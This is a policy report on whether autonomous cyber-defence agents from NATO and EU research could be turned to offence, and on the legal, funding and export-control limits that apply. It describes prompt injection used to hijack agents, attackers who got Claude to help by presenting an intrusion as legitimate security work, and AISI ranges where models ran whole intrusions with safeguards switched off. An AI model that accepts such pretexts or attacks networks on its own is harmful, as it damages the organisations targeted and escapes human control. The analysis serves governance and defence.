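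KTH's trained attacker works only in a simulator, but Lore runs real attack tools, so its owner could use it against an outside network with little change. It would be a poor choice for a secret operation against a competent defender, because it relies on publicly available techniques and sets off many alerts.

People who have worked with agents take what they learned to their next job. They know when an agent's judgement is reliable, how closely to supervise it, and what kinds of false alarm mislead a defending agent. This knowledge applies unchanged to any network. It is also scarce, because few military staff have used such agents under pressure. People with this experience include the participants in Crossed Swords 2026, who built agents during an exercise centred on offence.

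The table below is analysis. The ratings are judgements from published designs and tests, not measurements.

| Part | Works on someone else's network? | Usable without rebuilding? | Supplies something attackers lack? | Likely value to offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Only with administrator rights | Partly | No | Low |
| Planning | In principle | No | Little | Low |
| Stealth and self-protection | Partly | Partly | Little | Low |
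| Mobility | No | No | No | Very low |
| Coordination without contact | Yes, once agents are inside | No | Possibly | Low now, higher if the research succeeds |
| Learned policies | No | No | No | Very low |
| Simulators and cyber ranges | Used at home | Yes | Yes, for smaller states | Medium to high |
| Attacking agents that use real tools | Yes, from a foothold | Mostly | Little | Medium |
| Operators' experience | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |

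### Taking over the whole agent

An intruder who can redirect a working defending agent may gain more than by reusing any of its parts. The agent already has administrator rights, neighbouring systems trust it, and the intruder does not have to rebuild anything.

Attackers had already hijacked ordinary AI agents on their victims' computers by September 2025 and used them to manage the theft of data, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. A common way to misdirect a language-model agent is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. *Grand Challenges* calls prompt injection the foremost unsolved problem in the security of advanced models and cites a 2025 study in which researchers bypassed 12 recently published defences, with success rates above 90%.

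A small policy trained by reinforcement learning does not read text, so it is immune to hidden instructions, though an intruder could still feed it false alerts. A country that puts language models in charge of cyber defence therefore takes on the further risk that an intruder could capture them with such instructions.

### What an attacker would still need

Even the most reusable parts leave an attacker without four things.

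Neither AICA nor Lore had to gain a first foothold in a network from outside. The owner of a vehicle installs the AICA agent, and Lore began the Swedish tests with access to a workstation.

An attacker on a well-kept network also needs vulnerabilities that the owner has not patched, preferably ones nobody else knows about, called zero-days. AICA does not search for vulnerabilities, and the European Commission did not ask AIDA's developers to do so. ENISA's review of software projects and CERT Polska's work on MikroTik equipment both used AI to find unknown flaws, but with tools separate from the agents that respond to intrusions. Each flaw found this way is useful to an attacker until the owners install a patch.

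Knowledge of the target is harder to obtain through defence research. An agent on a friendly vehicle can start with a full description of the vehicle's computers. The owner of an enemy air-defence network hides such information, so an attacker has to collect it by espionage. That information may be as specific as which program must stop for a radar to fail.

Finally, someone has to authorise the operation. Under NATO's arrangement for sovereign effects, a member state makes that decision, which can be slow however fast the software is. In a paper on automated decisions in NATO CCD COE's *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, Jody Prescott cites a study of 21 US officers with experience of cyber operations. The officers found the procedures for responding to an attack so complex that it was unclear who had authority and what enemy activity justified a response.

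### The case that autonomy serves both sides

The strongest reason to expect parts of a defending agent to serve an attacker is that attack and defence need the same basic abilities. The organisers of the CCDCOE conference on automation where Prescott's paper appeared largely assumed this. In their foreword, Gabriel Jakobson and Rain Ottis described automated analysis and decision-making as the basis of both defensive and offensive actions. Prescott expected attack and defence to become harder to tell apart as both became more sophisticated.

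Alessandro Guarino, who worked for a firm in the Italian city of Vicenza, made the argument in most detail. His paper at the same conference, "Autonomous Intelligent Agents in Cyber Offence", starts with a definition. A truly autonomous agent

1. belongs to a particular environment, and may be useless outside it;
2. senses that environment and acts on it;
3. pursues a goal, which in war means an assigned target;
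4. keeps acting over time;
5. has an internal model of its environment and a measure of how desirable each state is;
6. learns from experience, and may change its model and even its goals.

By this standard, even Stuxnet, the most advanced cyber weapon known at the time, was not an autonomous agent. Guarino noted that it had no map of the network it was on, did not learn, and selected targets by criteria its programmers had set in advance.

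AICA is designed to have all six features, including sensors, a world model, goals, scores for different situations and a learning function that can, in its fullest form, revise the goals. The overlap is unsurprising because Guarino drew on a standard AI textbook and the NATO group also began with the textbook model of an agent.

Guarino then described how such an agent might survey a target network, find weaknesses, plan a way in and adjust when the defenders responded. A group of simple agents that shared information would have no central controller for defenders to disable. Agents would also need much less advance information about the target than ordinary cyber weapons do, because they could gather it themselves. He thought this would make offence more attractive, and called for international agreements to prevent something like an arms race.

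He also saw that such agents would be hard to command. Precise goals would help keep an agent within the law, but commanders would be tempted to let it attack other targets it came across. They would also have to decide whether it could receive orders during its mission, including an order to destroy itself. The AICA designers later faced a similar problem with their defensive agent, because an agent that hides well is also hard for its own side to supervise.

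Guarino later joined the defensive work. He contributed to the report by Kott and colleagues on the 2017 Prague workshop, and he wrote AICA Release 2.0 with Kott and nine others. So the group that designed NATO's defending agent included someone who had already thought carefully about offensive ones. This is good evidence that the two subjects share ideas and people, but poor evidence that AICA was meant for offence, because his published work moved from offence to defence. In 2013 he wrote that he was working on a possible implementation of an autonomous agent, but he described no finished software in the paper and called its subject highly speculative.

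The six shared features are also general enough to fit a self-driving car, so having them does not mean that software can break into a network. Two agents can have the same overall structure and share no useful code. Guarino's first point, that an agent may be useless outside the environment it was designed for, is a good reason to doubt that a defending agent could easily be adapted for attack.

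In the more recent *Grand Challenges*, the West Point researchers argue that technical advances meant for defence often help attackers too, and that without good governance they reach adversaries as readily as defenders. Tools that search for vulnerabilities are a good example. OpenAI's Aardvark reads source code, checks in an isolated environment whether a suspected flaw is real, and then writes a repair. An attacker could use the first two of these steps.

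The same agenda also contains evidence that agents built to defend networks would be hard to use for attack. Most of these agents use reinforcement learning and struggle on unfamiliar networks, while the attacking agents it describes are mostly based on language models. If developers cannot easily move an agent to another friendly network, it will be even harder to turn against an enemy's. The agenda came out of three months of discussions among researchers at a US military institute, so it offers informed opinion on transfer rather than test results.

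Britain's plans show a more direct way for defence to produce offensive software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is developing a system called Cyber Shield, which The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes as covering government networks and critical infrastructure. It will combine "red" and "blue" agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. The red agents will look for weaknesses in friendly systems. If any part of the programme is later used for offence, it is much more likely to be the red agents than the blue ones.

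### The case that defence is a different job

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. One of his examples of a technical problem is whether working code exists for a particular vulnerability. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) relays some of the problems defenders face. Someone has to pay for a new server, find a time when systems can go offline for repairs, and approve a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break.

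Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's argument that automated systems do well when there is a clear signal of success, as in an attack, where the malware either makes contact with its owner or does not. Because defence often has no such signal, and its mistakes happen on the live systems it is meant to protect, Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

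Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that each of an attacker's attempts has a 5% chance of working and that failures cost nothing. After 60 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95%

Now suppose that a defending agent takes 60 actions on a live network, each with a 1% chance of breaking something important. The chance of at least one breakdown is

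1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup> ≈ 45%

The defender's individual actions are far more reliable than the attacker's, but the attacker can afford to fail 59 times.

Chismon explains why AI helps attackers more than defenders. The further inference that attackers would have little use for defensive software is reasonable. Much of the work on a defending agent goes into recognising false alarms, avoiding disruption, undoing mistakes and explaining decisions to people. In the Crate trial, the agents lost many of their points by shutting down healthy machines, which an attacker seeking disruption would not need to avoid.

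Removing a defending agent's safeguards would not be enough to make it a good attacker, even if restraint is easier to remove than to add. Without safeguards, a CAGE defender would restore and isolate machines more recklessly, but it would still have no way to enter a network.

A better objection is that armed forces and spies are careful attackers. A commander who wants to disable an air-defence network for one hour has to predict the side effects, including those on civilians. A spy must avoid damage that would attract attention. *Grand Challenges* points out that no current benchmark measures whether an attacking agent can weigh results against the risk of being identified, or stay hidden throughout a long campaign.

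Suppose that each attempt by an attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of exposing and ending the operation. The chance of success before exposure then cannot exceed 5 ÷ (5 + 5), or 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes. Such an attacker has to consider the consequences of each step, much as a defender does, and could benefit from better methods for predicting them.

Chismon's distinction therefore applies best to criminals who don't mind causing damage, and less well to the operations that NATO members would probably run. Even in those operations, the useful part would be the research on how to predict an action's effects, since the predictions themselves would apply only to the friendly system.

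### The case that general-purpose models have overtaken both

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether advanced AI models can carry out a whole intrusion without human help. One of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, became the first model to complete the attack.

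In May, AISI reported further results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results on the institute's hardest range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

| Month in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
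| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which would be unlikely if its true success rate on this cyber range were below about 78%, so it is consistent as well as capable. Part of the West Point agenda is therefore out of date, because it described inconsistency and trouble with long sequences of steps as major weaknesses of attacking agents.

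These are general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic also sell for writing software and answering questions. Lore depends on rules and machine-learning models that the Swedish Defence Research Agency had to build for the purpose. Nobody has published a test of Lore and the general-purpose models on the same range. But Lore's best results came on a network that suited it, while the two Astra models found routes into Zero Energy that AISI had not intended. If a government can rent such a model, it has little reason to convert a defending agent.

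The tests have important limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which would refuse many such requests in normal use. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 notes. In AISI's earlier ranges, the attacker started inside the network and faced no penalty for setting off alerts. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) adds that Mythos Preview struggled to get into a hardened network with active defenders. Mythos Preview is an older model, so the result may not hold for the Astra models, but their December test doesn't settle whether it does.

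Real attacks also support the argument. An autonomous attack in September 2025 used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the attack to a group working for the Chinese state. By November 2026 the NCSC had published advice in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on attacks made with "agentic offensive frameworks" that it had seen since September.

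A government might still want its own agents because it doesn't control the commercial ones. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a US export-control order in mid-2026 that required Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models and in practice disabled them for every customer. A European cyber command that relied on such a model could lose it during an operation. RUSI, a British defence think tank, sees avoiding dependence on the leading AI companies as a long-term question for government and defence.

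Models that anyone can download weaken this objection. In July 2026 AISI estimated that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models on offensive cyber tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched a leading closed model from June on three new cyber ranges, though neither completed the hardest. Nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, and its users can remove its safeguards. A cautious armed force may not want to base its operations on Chinese software, but it now has an alternative to relying on an American supplier or building everything itself.

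Model size is a more lasting obstacle for an attacker. A model that needs a rack of servers cannot run inside an isolated radio or vehicle, and without a connection to the target, the attacker cannot run the model elsewhere and send commands in. Research on small agents for such equipment could therefore remain useful to offence for longer than other work on defending agents.

General-purpose models greatly reduce the value of specialised attackers and the planning software behind them, but increase the value of ranges and experienced staff. A cyber unit that adopts a powerful model still needs a safe place to test it and people who can tell when it has gone wrong. AISI designed its harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, so an agency responsible for defence has already helped to build ranges used to measure AI's ability to attack.

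### Routes from defence to offence

A specialist who spends three years on a NATO task group can later join an offensive unit in their own country and use what they learned. Guarino, for example, has contributed to work on both defence and offence. In small countries with few specialists, the same people may well do both jobs, but public documents rarely reveal who works in offensive units.

Companies in European Defence Fund projects can use what they learn in other products. Indra's platform for managing AIDA's agents, which the component table leaves out, may be the most reusable product, because such software depends little on what the agents do. An offensive unit would need something similar to manage a group of attacking agents. Indra has not announced any such use.

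The AICA working group has put its prototype code on GitHub, and anyone, including governments hostile to NATO, can download the CAGE simulator. Lore's code is closed. Public code is the easiest thing to obtain, but apart from the simulators, most of it is of the kinds least useful for offence.

The Estonian foundation CR14 coordinates both AIDA and CITADEL Range, so one organisation has experience with defending agents and with the networks where attackers practise. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials. These were not NATO exercises, but attacking agents on a military range could also reach real systems by accident.

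National cyber commands are the most plausible end users because they can supply much of what the research lacks. They can draw on intelligence about the target, may already have access to the target's systems, and can obtain authority from their governments. Estonia's Cyber Command led one of the two headquarters at Crossed Swords 2025, and Romania's defence ministry takes part in AIDA. Neither is evidence that an offensive unit has received any of the software.

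### Documented cases

Attackers have often adopted tools made for security work. Companies buy Cobalt Strike, for example, to test their own defences, and criminal groups have used pirated copies for years. *Grand Challenges* reports that the attackers in September 2025 used Claude to direct open-source software for penetration testing. Csernatoni and Pawlak explain that the attackers got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as legitimate security activity.

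Attackers have also used leaked government tools. The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, code that exploits a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world the next month. EternalBlue was built for offence, so it is evidence that government tools can leak, but not that defence research can be reused in attacks.

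More recent cases involve general-purpose models. Russian state hackers attacked Ukrainian targets with malware that used a language model to generate its commands as it ran. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also describe an intrusion into Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers used Claude together with OpenAI's models. In all these cases, attackers used something that already worked on real machines, which most defending agents from NATO and EU research do not yet do.

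None of these cases involves a NATO research group or a European Defence Fund project, but this is only weak evidence that no such transfer has taken place. Victims investigate criminal attacks, but a cyber command that adapted a defending agent would keep the work secret, and its targets would be unlikely to recognise where the software came from.

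## Technical, legal and funding limits on what the agents may do

A cyber command that wants to use a defensive agent for attack faces limits set by designers, lawyers and funding bodies. Some are built into the software, while others apply to the project that develops it or the state that uses it.

### Lists of permitted actions

The AICA planner chooses from a stored list of actions and the conditions each one requires. If the list has no action for entering another organisation's server, the planner cannot include one in a plan. This limit works without a radio link and does not depend on the agent's judgement.

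A list of permitted actions does little to restrict an agent if one of those actions is very broad. The agent that Kott and colleagues describe can install software, so without further checks it could install a program that does something not on the list. AGENTX, the minimal agent that manages decoy servers, is safer in this respect because none of its four kinds of action alters anything outside its own cloud system.

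The list restricts the agent but not its owner. Kott and colleagues want a remote controller to be able to update the agent's software after deployment. Commanders need this to repair faults, but they could also use it to add offensive actions. The proposed rule that an agent must delete itself outside its own network has a similar weakness, since whoever defines the network's boundary can redraw it. Digital signatures can keep an enemy from making such changes, but they don't stop the owner, who holds the keys.

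### Human approval when nobody answers

A person can catch mistakes that a list of actions cannot, for example by recognising that a maintenance crew caused an alert. But asking takes time. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *d* the extra damage an intruder does while the agent waits, and *c* the cost of acting on a false alarm. If the person always recognises a false alarm, asking first is better when

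(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *d*

If the chance that the alert is real is 43%, as in the earlier training example, the agent should ask for approval first if a wrong action would do more than about three-quarters of the damage that waiting would. Blocking one connection on a friendly computer usually does little harm and is easy to undo, so the agent should normally act at once. Deleting files on a foreign server could start a diplomatic dispute, so the agent should normally ask first, and it can limit the damage from waiting by blocking that server's traffic.

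Kott and colleagues suggest that a semi-autonomous agent could consult a human analyst when it has low or moderate confidence in a detection. This saves the analyst's time, but an agent that is confident and wrong might not consult the analyst.

If a request for approval gets no answer, an agent built to the AICA design decides alone, so an enemy who jams the radio can take the human out of the decision. Designers could instead forbid certain actions until a human approves them. Blue-17, the agent in the AICA scenario, could still isolate suspected malware after ten seconds without an answer, but it could not overwrite a neighbouring agent. If the enemy had taken over that neighbour, however, it would stay in place until the link returned.

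Commanders could easily keep human approval if the agents were used for offence, because they want control over their attacks as well as their defences. But in an offensive unit, a person would be approving steps of an intrusion.

### Remote override and logs

Orders to stop and requests for approval travel over the same link, so jamming blocks both. The AICA design also allows for a local controller, and a switch aboard the vehicle would work without a radio, but an unmanned craft would have nobody aboard to use it.

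Another option is a time limit, under which the agent would lose its authority to delete anything unless it received a fresh authorisation every few hours. It would then become harmless if its owner lost contact with it, but an enemy could disarm it by jamming the radio for long enough. A time limit is therefore poorly suited to an agent whose main purpose is to work during jamming.

Logs let commanders find out afterwards what happened, but they do not stop an action. The AICA scenario requires agents to keep compressed records of attacks and responses and upload them when they return to a safer area. To hide the records from the enemy, the agents would split them into fragments and spread these among many devices. An investigator could then reconstruct the records only if enough of the devices survived. Blue-17 might also destroy evidence when it overwrites Blue-23, including any that would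 show whether Blue-23 had really been compromised.

If a cyber command used the agent for offence, the agent's logs could still be accurate, but they would go to the command that ordered the attack. They would restrain that command only if an independent body, such as a parliamentary committee or a court, could read them.

### State responsibility and sovereignty

International law applies to the state that uses an agent, whatever the agent's designers intended. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* that lawyers have mostly discussed cyber operations and autonomous weapons separately. Delegates at UN talks on autonomous weapons have avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon, and the Pentagon left cyber capabilities out of its directive on autonomy in weapons, partly for lack of time. The book, published by the CCDCOE, brings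 the two subjects together.

In his chapter, Michael Schmitt argues that autonomy changes little in the rules on sovereignty and intervention. People program an agent and decide to use it, so the law does not treat it as an independent actor. If their decision is attributable to a state, the state is responsible for what the agent does. Autonomy mainly makes the consequences harder to predict.

Schmitt separates passive defence, which stays inside the defended system, from active defence, which reaches outside it. Passive defence is unlikely to violate another state's sovereignty, but active defence may, depending on its effects. More than trivial physical damage would clearly be a violation, and most lawyers would probably say the same of a permanent loss of function. France goes much further and treats any effect that another state produces on French territory by digital means as a violation.

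Britain took the opposite view in 2018, saying that there is no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. NATO's cyberspace doctrine, AJP-3.20, treats sovereignty as a rule, but Britain entered a reservation on this point. Allies that build agents to a common blueprint may therefore disagree about where those agents can lawfully act.

### A hard case: deleting malware in a third country

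Suppose malware on a NATO member's military network receives commands from a server in a country not involved in the attack. Nobody knows who controls the malware. The member's autonomous agent follows the connection, enters the server and deletes the program that sends the commands. No war is under way, and the server's host country has not given permission.

The AICA design would forbid this because it allows an agent to move only between friendly computers. If a state removed that restriction, legality would depend first on the damage the agent caused. Under the more common view, an agent that deleted only the malware and left the server working might cause too little harm to violate sovereignty. France would probably still call it a violation, but Britain would not.

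The purpose of the deletion matters too. Schmitt gives the example of an agent that detects criminal activity and breaks into foreign computers to stop it or gather evidence. This violates sovereignty even if it causes no damage, because only the state where the computers are located may enforce the law there or allow others to do so. A military could argue that it was protecting its own network rather than enforcing the law, but its actions would look much the same.

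Unlawful intervention is less likely, because it requires an attempt to coerce another state in matters that international law leaves that state free to decide, such as its elections or foreign policy. Deleting malware from a server is not normally an attempt to coerce a state in such matters.

If the deletion does violate sovereignty, the member state needs a legal justification:

| Justification | Main conditions | Would it cover the deletion? |
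|---|---|---|
| Consent | The third country agrees | Yes, within the terms of the agreement |
| Countermeasure | Another state has broken international law; the response is proportionate and aims to end the breach or obtain reparation | Not against an uninvolved country |
| Necessity | No other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger; no serious harm to another state's essential interests | Possibly, but not if blocking the traffic is enough |
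| Self-defence | An armed attack; a necessary and proportionate response | Very rarely |

A countermeasure would justify the action only towards the state responsible for the attack. If that state had used a server in a third country, the third country could still complain. That might change if the third country knew about the server and failed in a duty to act. A state must also normally give notice before it takes countermeasures, except in urgent cases. Several governments reject a strict notice rule where a warning would make the response less effective.

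Necessity is the best legal justification because it doesn't require the defending state to know who is behind the attack. But the danger has to be grave. Malware that threatens to shut down a national power grid might qualify, while malware on one parked vehicle almost certainly would not. Even with the power grid, the state would have to show that it could not protect itself from inside its own network.

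Self-defence is even harder to establish. In a later CCDCOE paper, *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, Stroppa notes that no state or international organisation had yet classed a cyber operation as an armed attack. States also disagree about whether they may act in self-defence against a private group in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop it.

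Stroppa considers it "highly problematic" to let an agent rely on countermeasures, necessity or self-defence by itself, because the agent would have to judge whether the attack was unlawful, whether a state was responsible and what response was proportionate. Language models have become much better at weighing mixed evidence since Stroppa wrote, but evidence of who ordered an attack may come from spies or intercepted conversations, which an agent on a military vehicle is unlikely to have access to. Stroppa thinks a state could cautiously use agents for retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts, such as cutting off another country's access to the state's own online services.

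If the server also belonged to a hospital and the deletion permanently disabled it, the member state could not escape responsibility by showing that it meant no harm, because a violation of sovereignty does not require intent. Schmitt argues that an honest mistake about the facts shouldn't excuse the state either, since the victim would then have to bear the consequences. Some of the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a widely used guide to the law of cyber operations, would excuse a reasonable mistake in a countermeasure, but most would not.

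The member state would face much less legal risk if its agent blocked the server's traffic within the state's own territory and left people to ask the third country to clean the server. Asking takes longer, but the delay does less damage while the traffic is blocked.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to check whether using it would break international law. The review can therefore affect an agent's design. Most NATO members are parties, but the United States is not.

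It is unclear whether a defending agent needs an Article 36 review. A program that deletes malware from its own computer hardly looks like a weapon. Liivoja and Väljataga note that whether even Stuxnet, which manipulated equipment at an Iranian nuclear site, was a weapon depends on the definition used. A government could reasonably conclude that an agent limited to its own computer falls outside Article 36.

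Using a defensive agent to attack should reopen the question of legal review, because the state would have a new means or method of warfare. Legal review is one of the few limits that such a change of purpose should trigger. An agent that learns during a mission raises a similar issue, since its behaviour may no longer match what the lawyers examined.

The review is a limited check on governments, because each state reviews its own weapon, usually in secret, and may decide that a peacetime intelligence operation is not warfare.

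### The ethics rules of the European Defence Fund

The European Defence Fund's rules bind a project more than they bind the states that later use its results. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), each consortium writes an ethics self-assessment, and the European Commission screens the proposal with help from independent experts before signing a funding agreement. The Commission must reject proposals that are not ethically acceptable, and the agreement must set conditions for ethically sensitive work.

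The Commission can stop or change a project before funding it. But the screening starts from what applicants disclose, and a company may not know that a government will later want to adapt its software for attack. The European Ombudsman and members of the European Parliament have also raised concerns about how little the public can learn about these checks.

Article 10(6) of the European Defence Fund regulation excludes from funding "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. In *The European Defence Fund*, Turek (2024) describes the regulation as the first binding EU act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

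The exclusion almost certainly does not cover AIDA or similar defensive agents. Deleting malware is not a lethal strike, even if an error leaves an aircraft unable to jam a missile. An attacking agent would probably fall outside it too. Shutting down a power station might kill hospital patients, but it would be difficult to call this a strike against humans. The exclusion would matter if an agent selected people as targets and fired a connected weapon at them. Even then, the wording requires only the possibility of human control, so lawyers would have to decide whether a stop button that works only with a radio link is enough.

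The same article excludes products that international law prohibits. No treaty specifically bans autonomous cyber agents, but the regulation's recitals, which explain its aims, make eligibility depend on later developments in international law, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* (2018). A future ban would therefore narrow what the fund could support.

The regulation also restricts how governments may use research results, but does not limit that use to defence. Each research project produces a special report on its aims, tests, results and possible military applications. National authorities may use this report only for purposes related to their armed, security or intelligence forces, including research, design, operation and training. A national intelligence service could therefore study a special report on automated penetration testing, the subject of the fund's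 2023 call, without breaking this rule. The report is a summary and wouldn't necessarily include the source code.

For development projects such as AIDA, the regulation deals mainly with foreign control. The companies must notify the Commission before they transfer ownership of the results to a country outside the fund, and must repay the grant if the transfer harms the EU's security interests. No equivalent rule covers a member state that buys a defensive product and adapts it for attack.

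### The AI Act and voluntary principles

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, as Csernatoni and Pawlak explain, so it does not fill this gap. An agent switched from military defence to military offence would remain exempt. Civilian use would end the exemption, so a company that sold the same agent to an electricity supplier could come under the Act.

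NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists six principles for the responsible use of military AI: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. Governability is the most relevant to cyber agents because it includes the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. An agent on a vehicle without a radio link might not meet this standard unless the crew could switch it off themselves.

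NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI do not distinguish defence from offence, so an attacking agent could satisfy all of them if it were lawful, reliable and well supervised. They are also political commitments, so a government that departed from them would face criticism from its allies but no court case. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence can help engineers decide what to test and document, but it is also only guidance, and a ministry may decide not to follow it.

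### Export controls on intrusion software

More than 40 states coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its lists cover tools that create, command or deliver "intrusion software", which is software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to take data or run outside commands. The lists also cover software specially designed or modified for military offensive cyber operations. EU countries apply these controls through EU and national law.

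Lore, the Swedish attacker that runs real attack tools, might well need an export licence. A defensive agent that its owner installs probably would not be covered by the controls on intrusion software, although its ability to hide could raise questions. If someone modified the agent for military attacks, the control on offensive software should apply, so a change of purpose can change how export law treats an agent.

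But these controls apply when software or technical knowledge leaves a country, so they do not stop a ministry from giving its defensive unit's agent to its offensive unit. Controls on dual-use software also generally exempt code that is already public, so they would do little to restrict the CAGE simulator or the AICA prototype on GitHub.

### Carnegie Europe's governance gap

Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the think tank Carnegie Europe in July 2026, argue that the EU has plenty of rules but that many don't fit autonomous agents. Regulators tend to assess a product before it goes on sale and expect it to behave the same way afterwards. An agent's behaviour can change with the data it reads and the tools it is given, and prompt injection can redirect it without anyone breaking into the system. Csernatoni and Pawlak also think the EU relies too much on the companies that develop AI models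 and too little on the organisations that deploy them.

Csernatoni and Pawlak want rules for what an agent does while it is running. Organisations that deploy agents would have to limit their access and actions, keep logs, watch for unusual behaviour and be able to suspend them. The EU's cybersecurity agency would help develop standards and lead the sharing of reports on failures. High-risk uses would need a documented risk assessment and political approval. They also call for international red lines against autonomous attacks on hospitals, civilian critical infrastructure and nuclear command systems.

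The red lines are the proposal most directly aimed at offence, because they would restrict which targets may be attacked, regardless of the software's origin. Compliance would be hard to verify, since a victim may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent chose each step of an attack. A ban on attacking hospitals by any cyber means would avoid that problem.

The main objection to tighter rules is that they would slow defenders down while attackers ignored them. Peter Margulies gives a related warning in Liivoja and Väljataga's book that reading the requirement of proportionality too strictly gives an advantage to the state that strikes first. He would allow the victim some latitude in choosing a response, provided that it takes all feasible precautions to limit harm. Csernatoni and Pawlak also worry about speed and want Europe to invest in AI that can detect and contain attacks faster.

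This objection is convincing for actions inside a defender's own network, where a delay of seconds may let malware spread. Requiring political approval to close a connection there would be absurd. The objection is weaker for actions on foreign computers, because the defender can often block the attack on its own network first. Speed can also do harm, as the needless shutdowns on the Crate range showed. Logging need not delay a response.

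National security remains the responsibility of European Union member states, so governments would have to accept most limits on military agents voluntarily. The European Defence Fund offers one way to do this. Before the EU pays for a prototype through the fund, the states that will help pay for the project, or that intend to buy or use the result, must agree on common technical specifications. These could set out which actions an agent may take without approval, what it must do when communications fail and who can read its logs. A government could still alter its own copy later, but it would be departing from terms agreed with its partners.
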